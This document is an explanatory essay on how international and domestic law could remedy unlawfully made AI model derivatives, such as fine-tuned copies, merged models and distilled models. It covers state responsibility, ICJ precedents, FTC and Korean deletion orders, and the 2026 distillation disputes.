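# Remedies for unlawful model derivatives and how to verify that weights were deleted

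## Unlawful derivatives and the bodies that could rule on them

An unlawful model derivative is an AI model made from another model in breach of a legal obligation. International law applies when one state (the injured state) controls the original, a maker in another state produces the derivative, and that second state (the responsible state) is answerable for what the maker did. A court or other body that finds a breach may be able to order the responsible state to destroy the derivative, take it off the market or pay for the harm. The injured state may also rely on the decision to justify steps that would otherwise be unlawful.

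No international body appears to have ruled on a case about an unlawful model derivative. The legal consequences therefore have to be inferred from the general law of state responsibility, orders that national authorities have made against companies, and arms control. Deletion also raises an engineering problem. A model is a set of files that can be copied perfectly, and a holder who swears that every copy is gone may be lying or mistaken.

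### What a derivative keeps of its original

A language model consists of code, which specifies a long sequence of multiplications and additions, and weights, which are the numbers used in them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The code is short and much of it is public, so the weights hold most of what the developer paid for. Their size on disk is the number of weights (also called parameters) times the bytes each one takes up. A model with 1 trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte (TB), which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

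Copying is the simplest way to make a derivative and the easiest to prove, because every number in the weights stays the same. A hash, a short digest computed from a file, is identical for the original and the copy, and almost certainly differs if even one bit has changed.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small set of examples, to suit it to some task. Each weight *w* becomes *w* + Δ, where Δ is tiny compared with *w* for most weights, so almost all the numbers in the new file are the same as the old ones or very close to them. The hash no longer matches, but anyone who can compare the two files will see the resemblance. A popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small add-on instead. For a 10,000 by 10,000 table of weights, a rank-16 add-on has 16 × (10,000 + 10,000) = 320,000 numbers, compared with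 100 million in the table. The add-on can be stored in a separate file that contains none of the original weights but is useless without them.

Merging combines the weights of models that have the same shape, most simply by averaging: *m* = α*x* + (1 − α)*y*, where *x* is a weight in the original, *y* its counterpart in the other parent model, and α the original's share. When α is one half, the original contributes half of every merged weight, though perhaps none of them equals its counterpart in the original. A firm that deletes the original but keeps the merged model and the other parent can recover the original, up to rounding error, if it knows α, by computing *x* = (*m* − (1 − α)*y*)/α.

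Compression makes a model file smaller. One method, quantisation, stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from eight bits to four halves the file and cuts the possible values of each weight from 256 to 16, so the weights are stored less precisely. Another method, pruning, removes the weights that matter least and keeps the rest.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, defines distillation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) as training a less capable model (the "student") on the outputs of a stronger one (the "teacher"). The student acquires the teacher's behaviour, but it can have its own architecture, size and starting weights, so the two may have no weights in common. The student's developer only needs an account that can query the teacher, not a copy of its weights. One teacher's answers may make up most of a student's training data or only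 a thousandth of it, and there is no accepted threshold above which the student counts as a derivative.

### Who could make a finding

A finding is a decision by a competent body that someone made a derivative in breach of an obligation. Competence is the difficult part of this definition, because no court has authority over a state merely because it is a state.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, hears contentious cases only between states, so an AI company would need its government to take up the claim. Both states must also consent. The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (Switzerland et al., 2014) lists four ways to do so: a standing declaration, a treaty clause, a special agreement for one dispute, or consent after the other side has filed. A standing declaration would suit a case about weights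 well, because under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute (reproduced on the reference page *International Court of Justice*) it can cover both the facts that would amount to a breach and the reparation due. But the United Nations list of declarations has no entry for China, and the United States withdrew its own in the 1980s, so a case between them would need one of the other three forms of consent. Treaty clauses have played the greater part in bringing cases to the Court, a pattern that *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) sets out to explain.

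Where the Court has jurisdiction, its judgments are binding and final. If one state doesn't comply, the other can take the matter to the Security Council, where China and the United States each hold a veto. The Court may also order provisional measures before judgment to prevent irreparable damage, according to the seven states' handbook. Such measures could matter a great deal if a firm were about to publish its weights.

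Two states can set up an arbitral tribunal instead, again only if both agree. They choose the arbitrators, so they can pick people who understand machine learning. They can also keep the hearings closed, which a state would surely want if its secret weights had to be compared. A treaty can also have its own body to judge compliance. For example, the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency can find that a state has not complied with its nuclear safeguards agreement and report it to the Security Council. No such body exists for AI, though several proposed treaties would create one.

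World Trade Organization panels are easier to reach because every member accepted them on joining, but they apply only the organisation's own agreements. The closest provision is Article 39 of TRIPS, its agreement on intellectual property, which requires members to protect secret business information against dishonest commercial use. Weights that a company keeps secret fit that description fairly well. A complaint about distillation would be hard to win, because distillation uses answers that the company sells to its customers, and those fit the description poorly.

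National courts face the fewest obstacles, and one has already ruled on a copied model. On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment against Yiruike, the company behind the photo app B612. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had trained a model that turns selfies into cartoon characters, and the court held that Yiruike had used the model's architecture and parameters without permission. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court found the two companies' models highly identical, down to the data in their convolutional layers (the parts that process images), and Yiruike submitted no evidence of substantial differences. The court based its ruling on China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not on copyright law. *The Evolving China's Judicial Practice in Anti-Unfair Competition* (Xu, 2025) reports that China's Supreme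 People's Court later included a ruling on the same facts among eight typical cases.

The comparison worked because Yiruike's model still contained Douyin's numbers. The same method might have found nothing in a distilled model. The ruling bound a company under Chinese law and did not address whether one state had wronged another. National courts seldom decide that question because foreign states are immune from most suits. Regulators face the same limits. The US Federal Trade Commission has required companies to destroy models, but for breaches of American law.

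A body with jurisdiction still needs a rule to apply, and few exist. No known treaty in force controls who may hold, copy or train on model weights. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but has no rule on the custody of weights. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty states coordinate their export-control lists, is a political undertaking, not a treaty.

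Individual states impose controls, but these can be short-lived. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the restriction about three weeks later, according to the German broadcaster DW. Such an order binds the company that receives it but places no obligation on other states.

### The accusations of 2026

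The underlying dispute is about distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and it says the laboratories used proxy services that resell access, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The company based its attributions on network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

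According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put the figure for Alibaba at over 151 million between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. The September document also alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. If SenseTime deceived nobody at Anthropic, a body ruling on the case would have to decide how far down this supply chain responsibility for a breach extends.

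The US government adopted the charge on 8 September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory alleges that they extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Under the law of state responsibility, a private firm's conduct normally counts as the state's own only if the state instructed or controlled it, and awareness falls well short of that. OpenAI made a further accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

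According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the US accusations groundless and without legal basis, and said distillation is a common and neutral technique that American firms also use, some of them on Chinese models. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the accusations smears and credited China's progress to self-reliance. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, objected that the advisory offered no evidence.

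No tribunal has ruled on any of these accusations. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by SCSP, a Washington think tank that takes the threat seriously, describes the exchange counts as allegations by the providers that nobody has independently verified. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers had already questioned US officials' claim in July that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model, pointing to a lack of evidence. The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It places DeepSeek's extraction between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its source models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025. This may only be careless drafting, but a respondent state's lawyers would challenge it first.

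The two sides disagree less about distillation itself than their statements suggest. Anthropic and the American agencies both accept the technique as legitimate, but object to access gained through false identities, stolen payment details, and proxies that evade regional restrictions. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) makes the same distinction between legitimate distillation and fraud. It also argues that distillation explains less of China's progress than Washington believes, and that the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

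China's point that American firms distill Chinese models is a weak answer to a complaint about access, because the ministry itself says those models are open to everyone. Its point about legal basis is much stronger, because the advisory's stated complaint is that Chinese firms violated American companies' terms of use. Those terms are private contracts, and a firm that breaks one does not by itself put its government in breach of an obligation to the United States. Washington has threatened sanctions and Beijing has promised to respond, but neither has named a treaty that would settle the matter.

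### An invented example

An invented case is more useful for working through the remedies, because the real dispute has produced no finding and involves only one kind of derivative. State A controls a model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. A firm in State B has obtained the weights and now holds three derivatives. A competent body has found that the firm made all three in breach of an obligation that State B owed to State A, and that State B is responsible for the firm's conduct.

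| Model | Parameters | Size | What survives of State A's weights | Accelerators needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | 1 trillion | 1 TB | Almost all the numbers | 6 |
| Merged model | 1 trillion | 1 TB | A share of each number | 6 |
| Distilled model | 100 billion | 0.1 TB | Possibly none | 1 |

The firm has published the distilled model, so people in many countries may have copies, and State B cannot simply order them to give those up. As far as anyone knows, the other two have stayed on the firm's machines.

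Across those machines, the firm has 100 petabytes (PB) of storage, or 100,000 TB, and 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Each accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1.92 PB, which could hold 1,920 copies of State A's model without using any disk storage. One copy of each of the three derivatives would take up 2.1 TB in total, about one part in 48,000 of the firm's storage.

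## Choosing a remedy under the law of state responsibility

Once a competent body has found State B responsible, general international law supplies the remedies unless a treaty between the two states provides its own. The standard text is the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a group of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify international law. The Articles are not a treaty. The Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments, but left open whether states should adopt them. Courts still use them, and the International Court of Justice (2010) cited Articles 34 to 37 when it described the customary rules on restitution.

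Under the Articles, a responsible state must stop any continuing breach and repair the injury. Repair can be restitution, compensation or satisfaction, alone or together. Deleting a model could fall under either duty, but State B has better defences if deletion is treated as repair.

### Stopping the breach

Article 30 obliges a state to cease a continuing wrongful act, but only if the rule it broke is still in force, as the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990 showed. After French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand, France agreed to keep two of them on the Pacific island of Hao for three years, but let them leave early. The tribunal refused New Zealand's request for their return because the three years had ended by the time it ruled. State A would have the same problem if its agreement with State B expired before the ruling. It could still claim reparation, since the end of an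 obligation does not cancel responsibility for earlier breaches.

Article 30 also covers assurances and guarantees of non-repetition, if circumstances require them. An assurance is usually a promise, while a guarantee involves a preventive step, such as a new law requiring AI firms to record where their weights came from. Courts rarely order either, because they presume that a state will act in good faith once it has lost a case.

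### Repairing the injury

Article 31 requires full reparation for the injury caused by the breach. The standard comes from the 1928 *Factory at Chorzów* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor. Reparation must, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences of the illegal act and re-establish the situation that would probably have existed without it.

Restitution, under Article 35, is narrower. It means restoring the situation that existed before the breach, rather than the one that would have existed without it. Members of the International Law Commission discussed this difference while drafting. It is easy to establish that the firm had none of the three derivatives before the breach, but nobody knows what would have happened without it. The firm might have built a comparable model honestly a year later. A tribunal ordering restitution can leave that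 question to the calculation of compensation.

Restitution comes first among the forms of reparation, as lawyers in the civil-law tradition would expect. Common lawyers would more readily have put compensation on the same level. The order matters less in practice because an injured state can usually choose money instead, as Finland did when it settled its dispute with Denmark over a bridge across the Great Belt strait.

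One of the two limits on restitution is material impossibility, as when the property no longer exists. Legal or political obstacles don't count, and under Article 32 the responsible state cannot use its own law as an excuse. If State B's constitution protected the firm's files as private property, State B would still owe the deletion and would have to find a lawful way to bring it about.

The other limit applies when restitution would impose "a burden out of all proportion to the benefit" of having it instead of compensation. The relevant benefit is therefore only the extra good that deletion would do State A beyond what a payment would do. Under the Commission's commentary on the Articles, only a grave imbalance counts, and doubtful cases are resolved in favor of the injured state. That state always prevails if the lack of restitution would endanger its political independence or economic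 stability.

In 1993 the International Law Commission proposed a similar protection for the wrongdoing state. That state would not have owed restitution that seriously jeopardised its economic stability, unless the injured state would suffer similarly without restitution. The 2001 text has no such exception. If State B's hospitals and banks had come to depend on the firm's models, State B could still argue that this adds to the burden of restitution, but that would not be decisive by itself.

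Both limits can apply in part. Article 35 requires restitution "to the extent that" it is possible and proportionate, so State B would have to delete whatever it could, even if some copies were out of reach.

Compensation, under Article 36, covers damage that restitution does not repair and that can be valued in money, including lost profits if the claimant can prove them. Satisfaction, under Article 37, addresses the affront to the state itself through an acknowledgement, an apology or, often, only the court's declaration that a breach took place. It can also include an inquiry or disciplinary action against the people involved. Satisfaction must not be humiliating or out of proportion to the injury, and its purpose is not to punish, so State A could not use it to make the firm destroy lawful models as a penalty.

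### Why it matters what deletion is called

The same act of deleting a file can count as either cessation or restitution, depending mainly on what State B had promised.

Suppose State B had promised to prevent anyone on its territory from holding State A's model. Under Article 14, the breach of a duty to prevent an event lasts as long as the event continues. The breach would then last as long as the firm kept the fine-tuned copy, and deleting it would be cessation. If State B had promised only to prevent copying and training, the breach would have ended when the firm finished making the derivative. The firm's continued possession of the file would be an effect of the completed breach, much as pain may outlast an act of torture, and deletion would be restitution.

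The finding in the example is that the firm *made* the derivatives in breach of an obligation. That finding alone points to restitution. State A would need to show that the obligation also covered keeping or using them.

State A has a strong reason to claim cessation, because the proportionality limit applies to restitution but not to cessation. A state must stop breaking a rule even if stopping is expensive. But claiming cessation also limits State A's freedom to settle. If State B owes the same continuing obligation to thirty other parties to a treaty, State A may be unable to accept a payment and let the firm keep the weights, because it cannot waive the obligation alone. Its lawyers would therefore probably plead cessation first and restitution in the alternative.

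State B can reasonably reply that cessation means ending the breach, not necessarily destroying the object. If the rule forbids holding the model without State A's consent, a licence from State A ends the breach as fully as deletion would. If the rule forbids only use, switching the model off is enough. State A can refuse to grant a licence, though, which weakens that argument. Unless a treaty gives State B some right to share the model, a tribunal that imposed a licence would let State B escape its duty of cessation by paying.

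State A could arguably seek deletion as a guarantee of non-repetition instead, because a firm that still has the weights can make another derivative. But State A would have to overcome the presumption of good faith, perhaps by showing earlier breaches or false statements about the files. A guarantee is more useful for material that restitution would not cover. For instance, the scripts that the firm used to collect answers from State A's model may have existed lawfully before the breach. Restitution to the earlier situation would leave them in place, while a guarantee could require the firm to destroy them.

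### Applying the limits to the example

If deletion counts as restitution, both limits apply. Restitution of weights has to mean destroying them. Returning a stolen statue takes it away from the thief, but a firm that sends back a copy of the weights can still keep its own, and State A gains nothing because it never lost its file. Wiping 2.1 TB costs almost nothing, so the burden on the firm is losing the use of the weights.

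The fine-tuned copy is the easiest case, and State B cannot rely on either limit. The firm can delete the copy, although finding every backup may be difficult. It would lose what it spent on fine-tuning, which is usually small compared with the cost of training the original. State A would regain sole control of a secret, which money cannot buy.

Although part of the merged model belongs to someone else, deleting it would leave the other parent model intact, because files can be copied, and that model's owner could go on using it. This distinguishes the merged model from the forests in the *Forests of Central Rhodopia* arbitration, which State B could cite against deletion. The arbitrator there refused restitution for three reasons taken together: the claimants were entitled only to a share of a forestry business, the forests had changed since their seizure, and third parties had acquired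 rights in them.

If the firm has lost its copy of the other parent model, it can usually recover it before deleting anything. In an equal merge, each weight of the other parent is 2*m* − *x*, where *m* is the merged weight and *x* is State A's. If the merged weight is 0.20 and State A's is 0.30, the other parent's is 0.10. The calculation requires State A's weights, so an inspector would have to watch the firm do it. The result is also distorted if the firm trained the merged model further. In that case deletion would destroy some legitimate work, but the loss would still not be out of all proportion. Letting the firm keep the merged model is a poor alternative, because a firm that also has the other parent can work out State A's weights.

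The firm has published one version of the distilled model, but it probably also has unreleased checkpoints (copies saved during training), which have to be considered separately. It can delete those, so it cannot claim that deletion is impossible, but it could argue that deletion is disproportionate. If most of the training data came from the answers of State A's model, the firm would lose little of its own. If only a thousandth did, it would lose a model built almost entirely from other material, and a tribunal might well order compensation, or retraining without the tainted data, instead. Deletion would also do State A little good if the checkpoint is an early one and a better version is free to download, but a lot of good if the firm had held back a stronger model.

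With the published version, restitution is materially impossible for copies outside State B's reach. State B must still make the firm take down the files it controls, and if the obligation covers distribution, keeping them online is a continuing breach that State B must end. Ordering the firm to delete its own copy would achieve almost nothing, since an employee could download it again in minutes. State A would do better with an order that stops the firm from using or selling the model, plus compensation for the copies that cannot be recovered.

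### What courts have ordered

International courts have considered similar requests about factories, dams and antiquities, and their record should make State A cautious. Even *Chorzów*, the source of the standard that reparation must wipe out the consequences of a breach, did not end in restitution. Poland had taken over a German-owned nitrate factory in Upper Silesia. By the time of the main judgment, Germany no longer wanted the factory back, and both sides agreed that returning it was impossible. The Court held that Poland had to pay the factory's value instead.

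State B would most often quote the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989. Czechoslovakia went ahead with a substitute scheme on its own territory and diverted the river in October 1992. Hungary asked for the return of the water, the restoration of the river, and the permanent suspension of the scheme.

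The International Court of Justice agreed that the diversion was unlawful, but held that Hungary had no right to abandon its part. The Court declined to order the demolition of the new dam. The power plant had been running for nearly five years, and the judges thought demolition would be "altogether out of touch with reality" if the existing structures could serve the treaty's aims. The Court ordered the two states to negotiate in good faith, to operate the works jointly unless they agreed otherwise, and to compensate each other.

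The Court's remedy complicates the rule that cessation has no proportionality limit. The diversion was a continuing breach, and Hungary had asked for it to stop. The Court ended the breach by bringing the scheme within the treaty, with Hungary as an equal partner in its operation and benefits. State B could propose the same for the merged model, with State A sharing control and revenue.

There are good reasons to resist the comparison. The 1977 treaty already provided for joint ownership, and Hungary and Slovakia were both at fault. A river also can't be secretly copied, whereas State A could share control of a model and still not know whether other copies existed.

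The Court also observed in the judgment that a remedy that would have been correct in 1989 or 1992 could be a miscarriage of justice in 1997. State A should therefore ask for provisional measures early, before the firm's customers come to rely on the derivatives.

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Argentina explicitly asked the International Court of Justice to order a pulp mill dismantled. A 1975 treaty required each country to notify and consult the other about works that might affect their shared river, but Uruguay let a company start building the mill before the negotiations had ended. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties but not its duties to protect the river. Dismantling was not an appropriate remedy, because the treaty would not have barred the mill once the negotiating period was over. The Court held that declaring the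 breach was sufficient satisfaction. It did not order cessation, because the procedural breaches were in the past, and it found no special circumstances that called for guarantees of non-repetition.

After this ruling, a state that merely failed to consult before a firm trained a derivative would have a strong argument against deletion. The reasoning helps State A if the treaty banned the derivative outright, since Argentina lost because its treaty had no such ban.

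The parties also disagreed about when to measure the burden. Argentina argued for the date of its application at the latest, because Uruguay had kept building while fully aware of the risk. Uruguay argued for the date of the judgment. The International Court of Justice did not have to decide. Argentina's position seems better for AI models. A firm can sign up many customers while a case is pending, and under Uruguay's rule each of them would make deletion less likely.

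Cambodia won an order for the return of property. Thailand had occupied the temple of Preah Vihear in 1954, and the International Court of Justice (1962) held that the temple stood on Cambodian territory. The judges therefore ordered Thailand, by nine votes to three, to withdraw its forces. They also ordered it, by seven votes to five, to return any objects its authorities might have removed since the occupation. The court's summary of the case mentions sculptures, fragments of monuments and ancient pottery. In the terms of the later Articles, the withdrawal looks like cessation and the return of the objects like restitution.

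The vote on returning the objects was close partly because Judges Tanaka and Morelli opposed it on procedural grounds. Their only objection was that Cambodia had not asked for the objects until March 1962, well over two years after it began the case. State A should therefore list everything it wants deleted, including checkpoints and merged models, in its first filing.

The Court also ordered Thailand to return any objects of the kinds Cambodia had named that Thai authorities might have taken, without first establishing which were missing. A tribunal could similarly order the deletion of every copy of a derivative without knowing how many existed. But vague orders can lead to later disputes. The Court told Thailand to leave the temple and "its vicinity", and the two countries continued to dispute the surrounding area. UN News' *UN court rules for Cambodia in Preah Vihear temple dispute with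 Thailand* (2013) reports that, after deadly clashes, the Court ruled again 51 years after its first ruling and again found that Thailand had to withdraw.

### Treaties with their own remedies

The rules described so far are defaults, and under Article 55, special rules in a treaty displace them, but only if the two conflict or the parties meant the special rule to be exclusive. Under World Trade Organization law, for example, a member that loses a case is supposed to withdraw the offending measure. Compensation is a temporary substitute when immediate withdrawal is impracticable, and it relates to future conduct, not past losses. If State A won a case there, it might get State B's policy changed but receive nothing for the harm already done.

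Courts do not readily infer that a treaty has excluded other remedies. In the pulp mill case, Uruguay argued that two articles of the river treaty made compensation the remedy for pollution. The judges held that clauses about pollution did not rule out other forms of reparation for a failure to consult. By contrast, the Court held that the Danube treaty governed the relationship between the two states above all other rules, and this is largely why the remedy was joint operation rather than restoring the river.

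A treaty on model weights could settle most of these arguments in advance. It could make possession of a derivative a breach in itself, so that deletion would always be cessation. It could set the share of training data above which a distilled model counts as a derivative, and the date for weighing the burden. Or it could make payment the only remedy, which would suit states that expect to be defendants. It could also borrow from the agreement that took the Danube case to court, which let either state ask for another judgment if the two could not agree within six months on how to carry out the first.

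Without such a treaty, State A's best choices would be roughly these:

| Weights | First-choice remedy | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | Deletion, as cessation if the obligation covers possession and otherwise as restitution | Compensation |
| Merged model | Deletion, after recovery of the other parent if necessary | Joint control or a licence, if State A agrees, plus compensation |
| Distilled model, unreleased checkpoints | Deletion, if State A's model supplied much of the training data | Retraining without that data, or compensation |
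| Distilled model, published version | An end to distribution and use by the firm, plus compensation for copies beyond recall | Compensation alone, with a declaration of breach as satisfaction |

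## Writing a deletion order

A tribunal's order to delete weights binds State B but not the firm that holds them. State B must therefore issue a second order to the firm under its own law, and the wording of that order determines what the firm may keep. The firm can lawfully keep a file that restores the model if the wording is too narrow, but State B can object that overly broad wording imposes a disproportionate burden.

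Domestic regulators have written deletion orders since 2019. Most come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and concern models that companies trained on personal data they had no right to use. These orders are useful templates, but a drafter has to adapt them because State A's complaint is about weights and outputs.

### The American wording

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users and trained algorithms on it to target advertisements. In 2019 the FTC ordered the company to destroy the algorithms along with the data. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) collects the key terms of that order and later ones like it.

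| Order | What had to go, besides the original data | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Any information or work product, including algorithms, that originated wholly or partly from the data | The first order of its kind |
| Everalbum, 2021 (photo storage) | Models or algorithms developed wholly or partly using the data | A defined term, "affected work product" |
| Ring, 2023 (home cameras) | Models or algorithms developed from staff's review of customers' videos | An exception where deletion is technically infeasible |
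| Rite Aid, 2024 (pharmacies) | Data, models or algorithms derived wholly or partly from customers' photos and videos | An instruction to pass on to third parties |

Small differences in these phrases would matter to State A. Suppose the firm runs its fine-tuned copy, saves a large set of answers and then deletes the copy. The answers are neither a model nor an algorithm, so the Everalbum wording might let the firm keep them. The Cambridge Analytica and Rite Aid wordings would not, because they also cover information or data that came from the forbidden source. The verbs differ too. If the firm only queried State A's weights from outside, it could argue that it did not develop a distilled model "using" them, but it could hardly deny that the model originated partly from them.

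Ring's exception for technically infeasible deletion is risky to copy, because a firm that can decide for itself what is infeasible has an easy excuse for keeping old backups. If State B wants such an exception, it should require the firm to prove to an independent expert that deletion is infeasible.

The FTC settles almost all its privacy cases, so American courts have had few chances to test this language. The agency also has not always demanded that companies delete their models. In 2023 it let Amazon keep voice-recognition models trained on children's recordings, and only barred the company from building or improving models with recordings it was required to delete.

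In January 2025 the FTC used similar deletion terms against the data brokers Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, but it has since become less keen on them. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying in March 2026 that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though all options remained open. The agency's settlements with Disney and the dating site OkCupid required no deletion. In June, however, it ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data, according to *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (Mealey's, 2026).

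### Korea's order to Alipay

A South Korean case is closer to the dispute between State A and State B, because the regulator told a foreign company to destroy a model. According to a press release by the country's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC, 2025), Apple had hired Alipay, a payment company of Chinese origin, to help connect payment methods to its services. Alipay's Singapore company built a model that scored each customer on whether they would have enough money to cover their App Store purchases.

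The data came from Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service. Three times between April and July 2018, it sent Alipay information on all its users, then about 16 million people, so that Alipay could build the model. The files included phone numbers, email addresses, account balances, and counts of each person's payments and transfers over the previous week. From 27 June 2019 to 21 May 2024, Kakao Pay sent further data every day, covering about 40 million people in all. Alipay used it to calculate scores and update the model. Kakao Pay also sent data on Android users, who had no use for a score at Apple's store.

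On 22 January 2025 the commission decided that Kakao Pay had sent the data abroad without proper consent. It fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and Apple about 2.4 billion won. It ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model, reasoning that this would deal with the root cause of the violations, but announced no fine for the company. The announcement gives no deadline for the destruction and does not mention certification or inspection.

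Kakao Pay sued to overturn the sanctions against it and lost. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the Seoul Administrative Court upheld the fine on 11 June 2026. Users had agreed to the use of their data for identification, authentication and billing, and the court held that this consent did not cover credit scoring by Alipay. Sung does not mention whether Alipay has destroyed the model, and the commission's press release came too early to record its destruction.

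The Korean announcement identifies the model by its function, which makes it easy to recognise, since Alipay must know which of its models calculated these scores. But if Alipay had copied the model and adjusted it to score another company's customers, the description, read literally, would not cover the copy. State B's order should name the firm's three known derivatives and give their hashes, but it also needs a general description that covers copies under other names.

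The case also shows why State A needs State B's help. A regulator can address an order to a company abroad and put pressure on any local business it does, but it cannot send inspectors into another country without that country's consent.

### Origin or contents

Copyright law suggests that a deletion order could also identify a model by what its weights contain. The US Copyright Act allows courts to order the destruction of articles "by means of which" unlawful copies may be reproduced, and the New York Times has relied on this provision to ask a court to destroy OpenAI models trained on its news articles.

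Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. In London, the picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, whose image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on Getty's photographs. The High Court held on 4 November that the model was not an "infringing copy", because its weights did not store the photographs and never had. A week later, the Regional Court of Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. OpenAI's models had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs almost word for word in response to simple prompts, and the court held that the weights therefore contained copies of the lyrics.

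The London and Munich rulings were both first-instance decisions. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, and the Munich ruling could be appealed when the court issued it. The cases differed in evidence as well as law. The Munich judges could compare the models' answers with the songs, whereas Getty did not argue that the weights contained its pictures.

State A should base its deletion order on the derivatives' origin rather than on whether they contain its weights. An order based on origin covers all three derivatives, but only the fine-tuned copy plainly contains the weights.

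### How much of a model has to be tainted

An order that identifies models for deletion by the data they came from needs a limit. Wilf-Townsend describes the FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" as a "no bad bytes" rule, under which one unlawful input requires deletion of the whole model. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or about 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If using those works had been unlawful, the FTC's wording would have required the destruction of GPT-4. Wilf-Townsend worries that anyone with a claim over a single blog post could threaten to destroy a company's main asset and extract a settlement far larger than the harm.

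Supporters of the rule see its severity as an advantage. Fines have often failed to deter large technology companies, and a deletion order does not require the regulator to put a price on lost privacy.

Wilf-Townsend proposes that a court first estimate how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful input. If most of it does, deletion is usually appropriate. Otherwise the court should consider how blameworthy the maker was, weigh the harm of keeping the model against the harm of destroying it, and ask whether a milder order would work. American courts do something similar when a building extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. If the builder made an honest mistake and demolition would be very expensive, they usually let the building stand and award the neighbour money.

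The first step can be hard, as it is for the merged model. Suppose the merged model would earn $100 million a year, while State A's model alone would earn $80 million and the other parent alone $60 million. Adding State A's model to the other parent raises earnings by $40 million, which suggests State A contributed 40% of the value. But adding the other parent to State A's model raises earnings by only $20 million, which suggests State A contributed 80%. One method Wilf-Townsend cites uses the Shapley value, which averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. For State A, that is ($80 million + $40 million)/2 = $60 million, or 60%.

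Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2025, objected that valuation problems like these could undo some of the main benefits of ordering deletion. Her criticism is fair, and the figures would be even less certain for secret models than in this example.

The rest of the test favours deleting the merged model, even at the 40% estimate. The firm keeps the other parent model, so it loses less than the merged model's full value. State A continues to face harm because the merged model can still reveal State A's weights, and no filter or restriction on use would prevent that while the file exists. If the firm knew where the weights came from, its conduct also counts against it.

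State A could then sell the firm permission to keep the model. Wilf-Townsend expects private claimants to make such bargains if a model is worth more to its maker than its destruction is worth to them. A regulator is less well placed to bargain because it does not bear the harm itself. State A is more like the private claimant, unless it owes other states a duty to insist on deletion.

In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Christina Lee argues that regulators have been using one name for two remedies. Disgorgement takes away what a wrongdoer gained, so it depends on how someone made the model. A product recall protects people from something dangerous, so it depends on what the model does in use, even if nobody broke the law in making it. Recalls range from a warning label or minor repair to an end to sales and a refund. Lee sees the Rite Aid order as a move towards recall because the FTC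 objected to the chain's unfair use of facial recognition.

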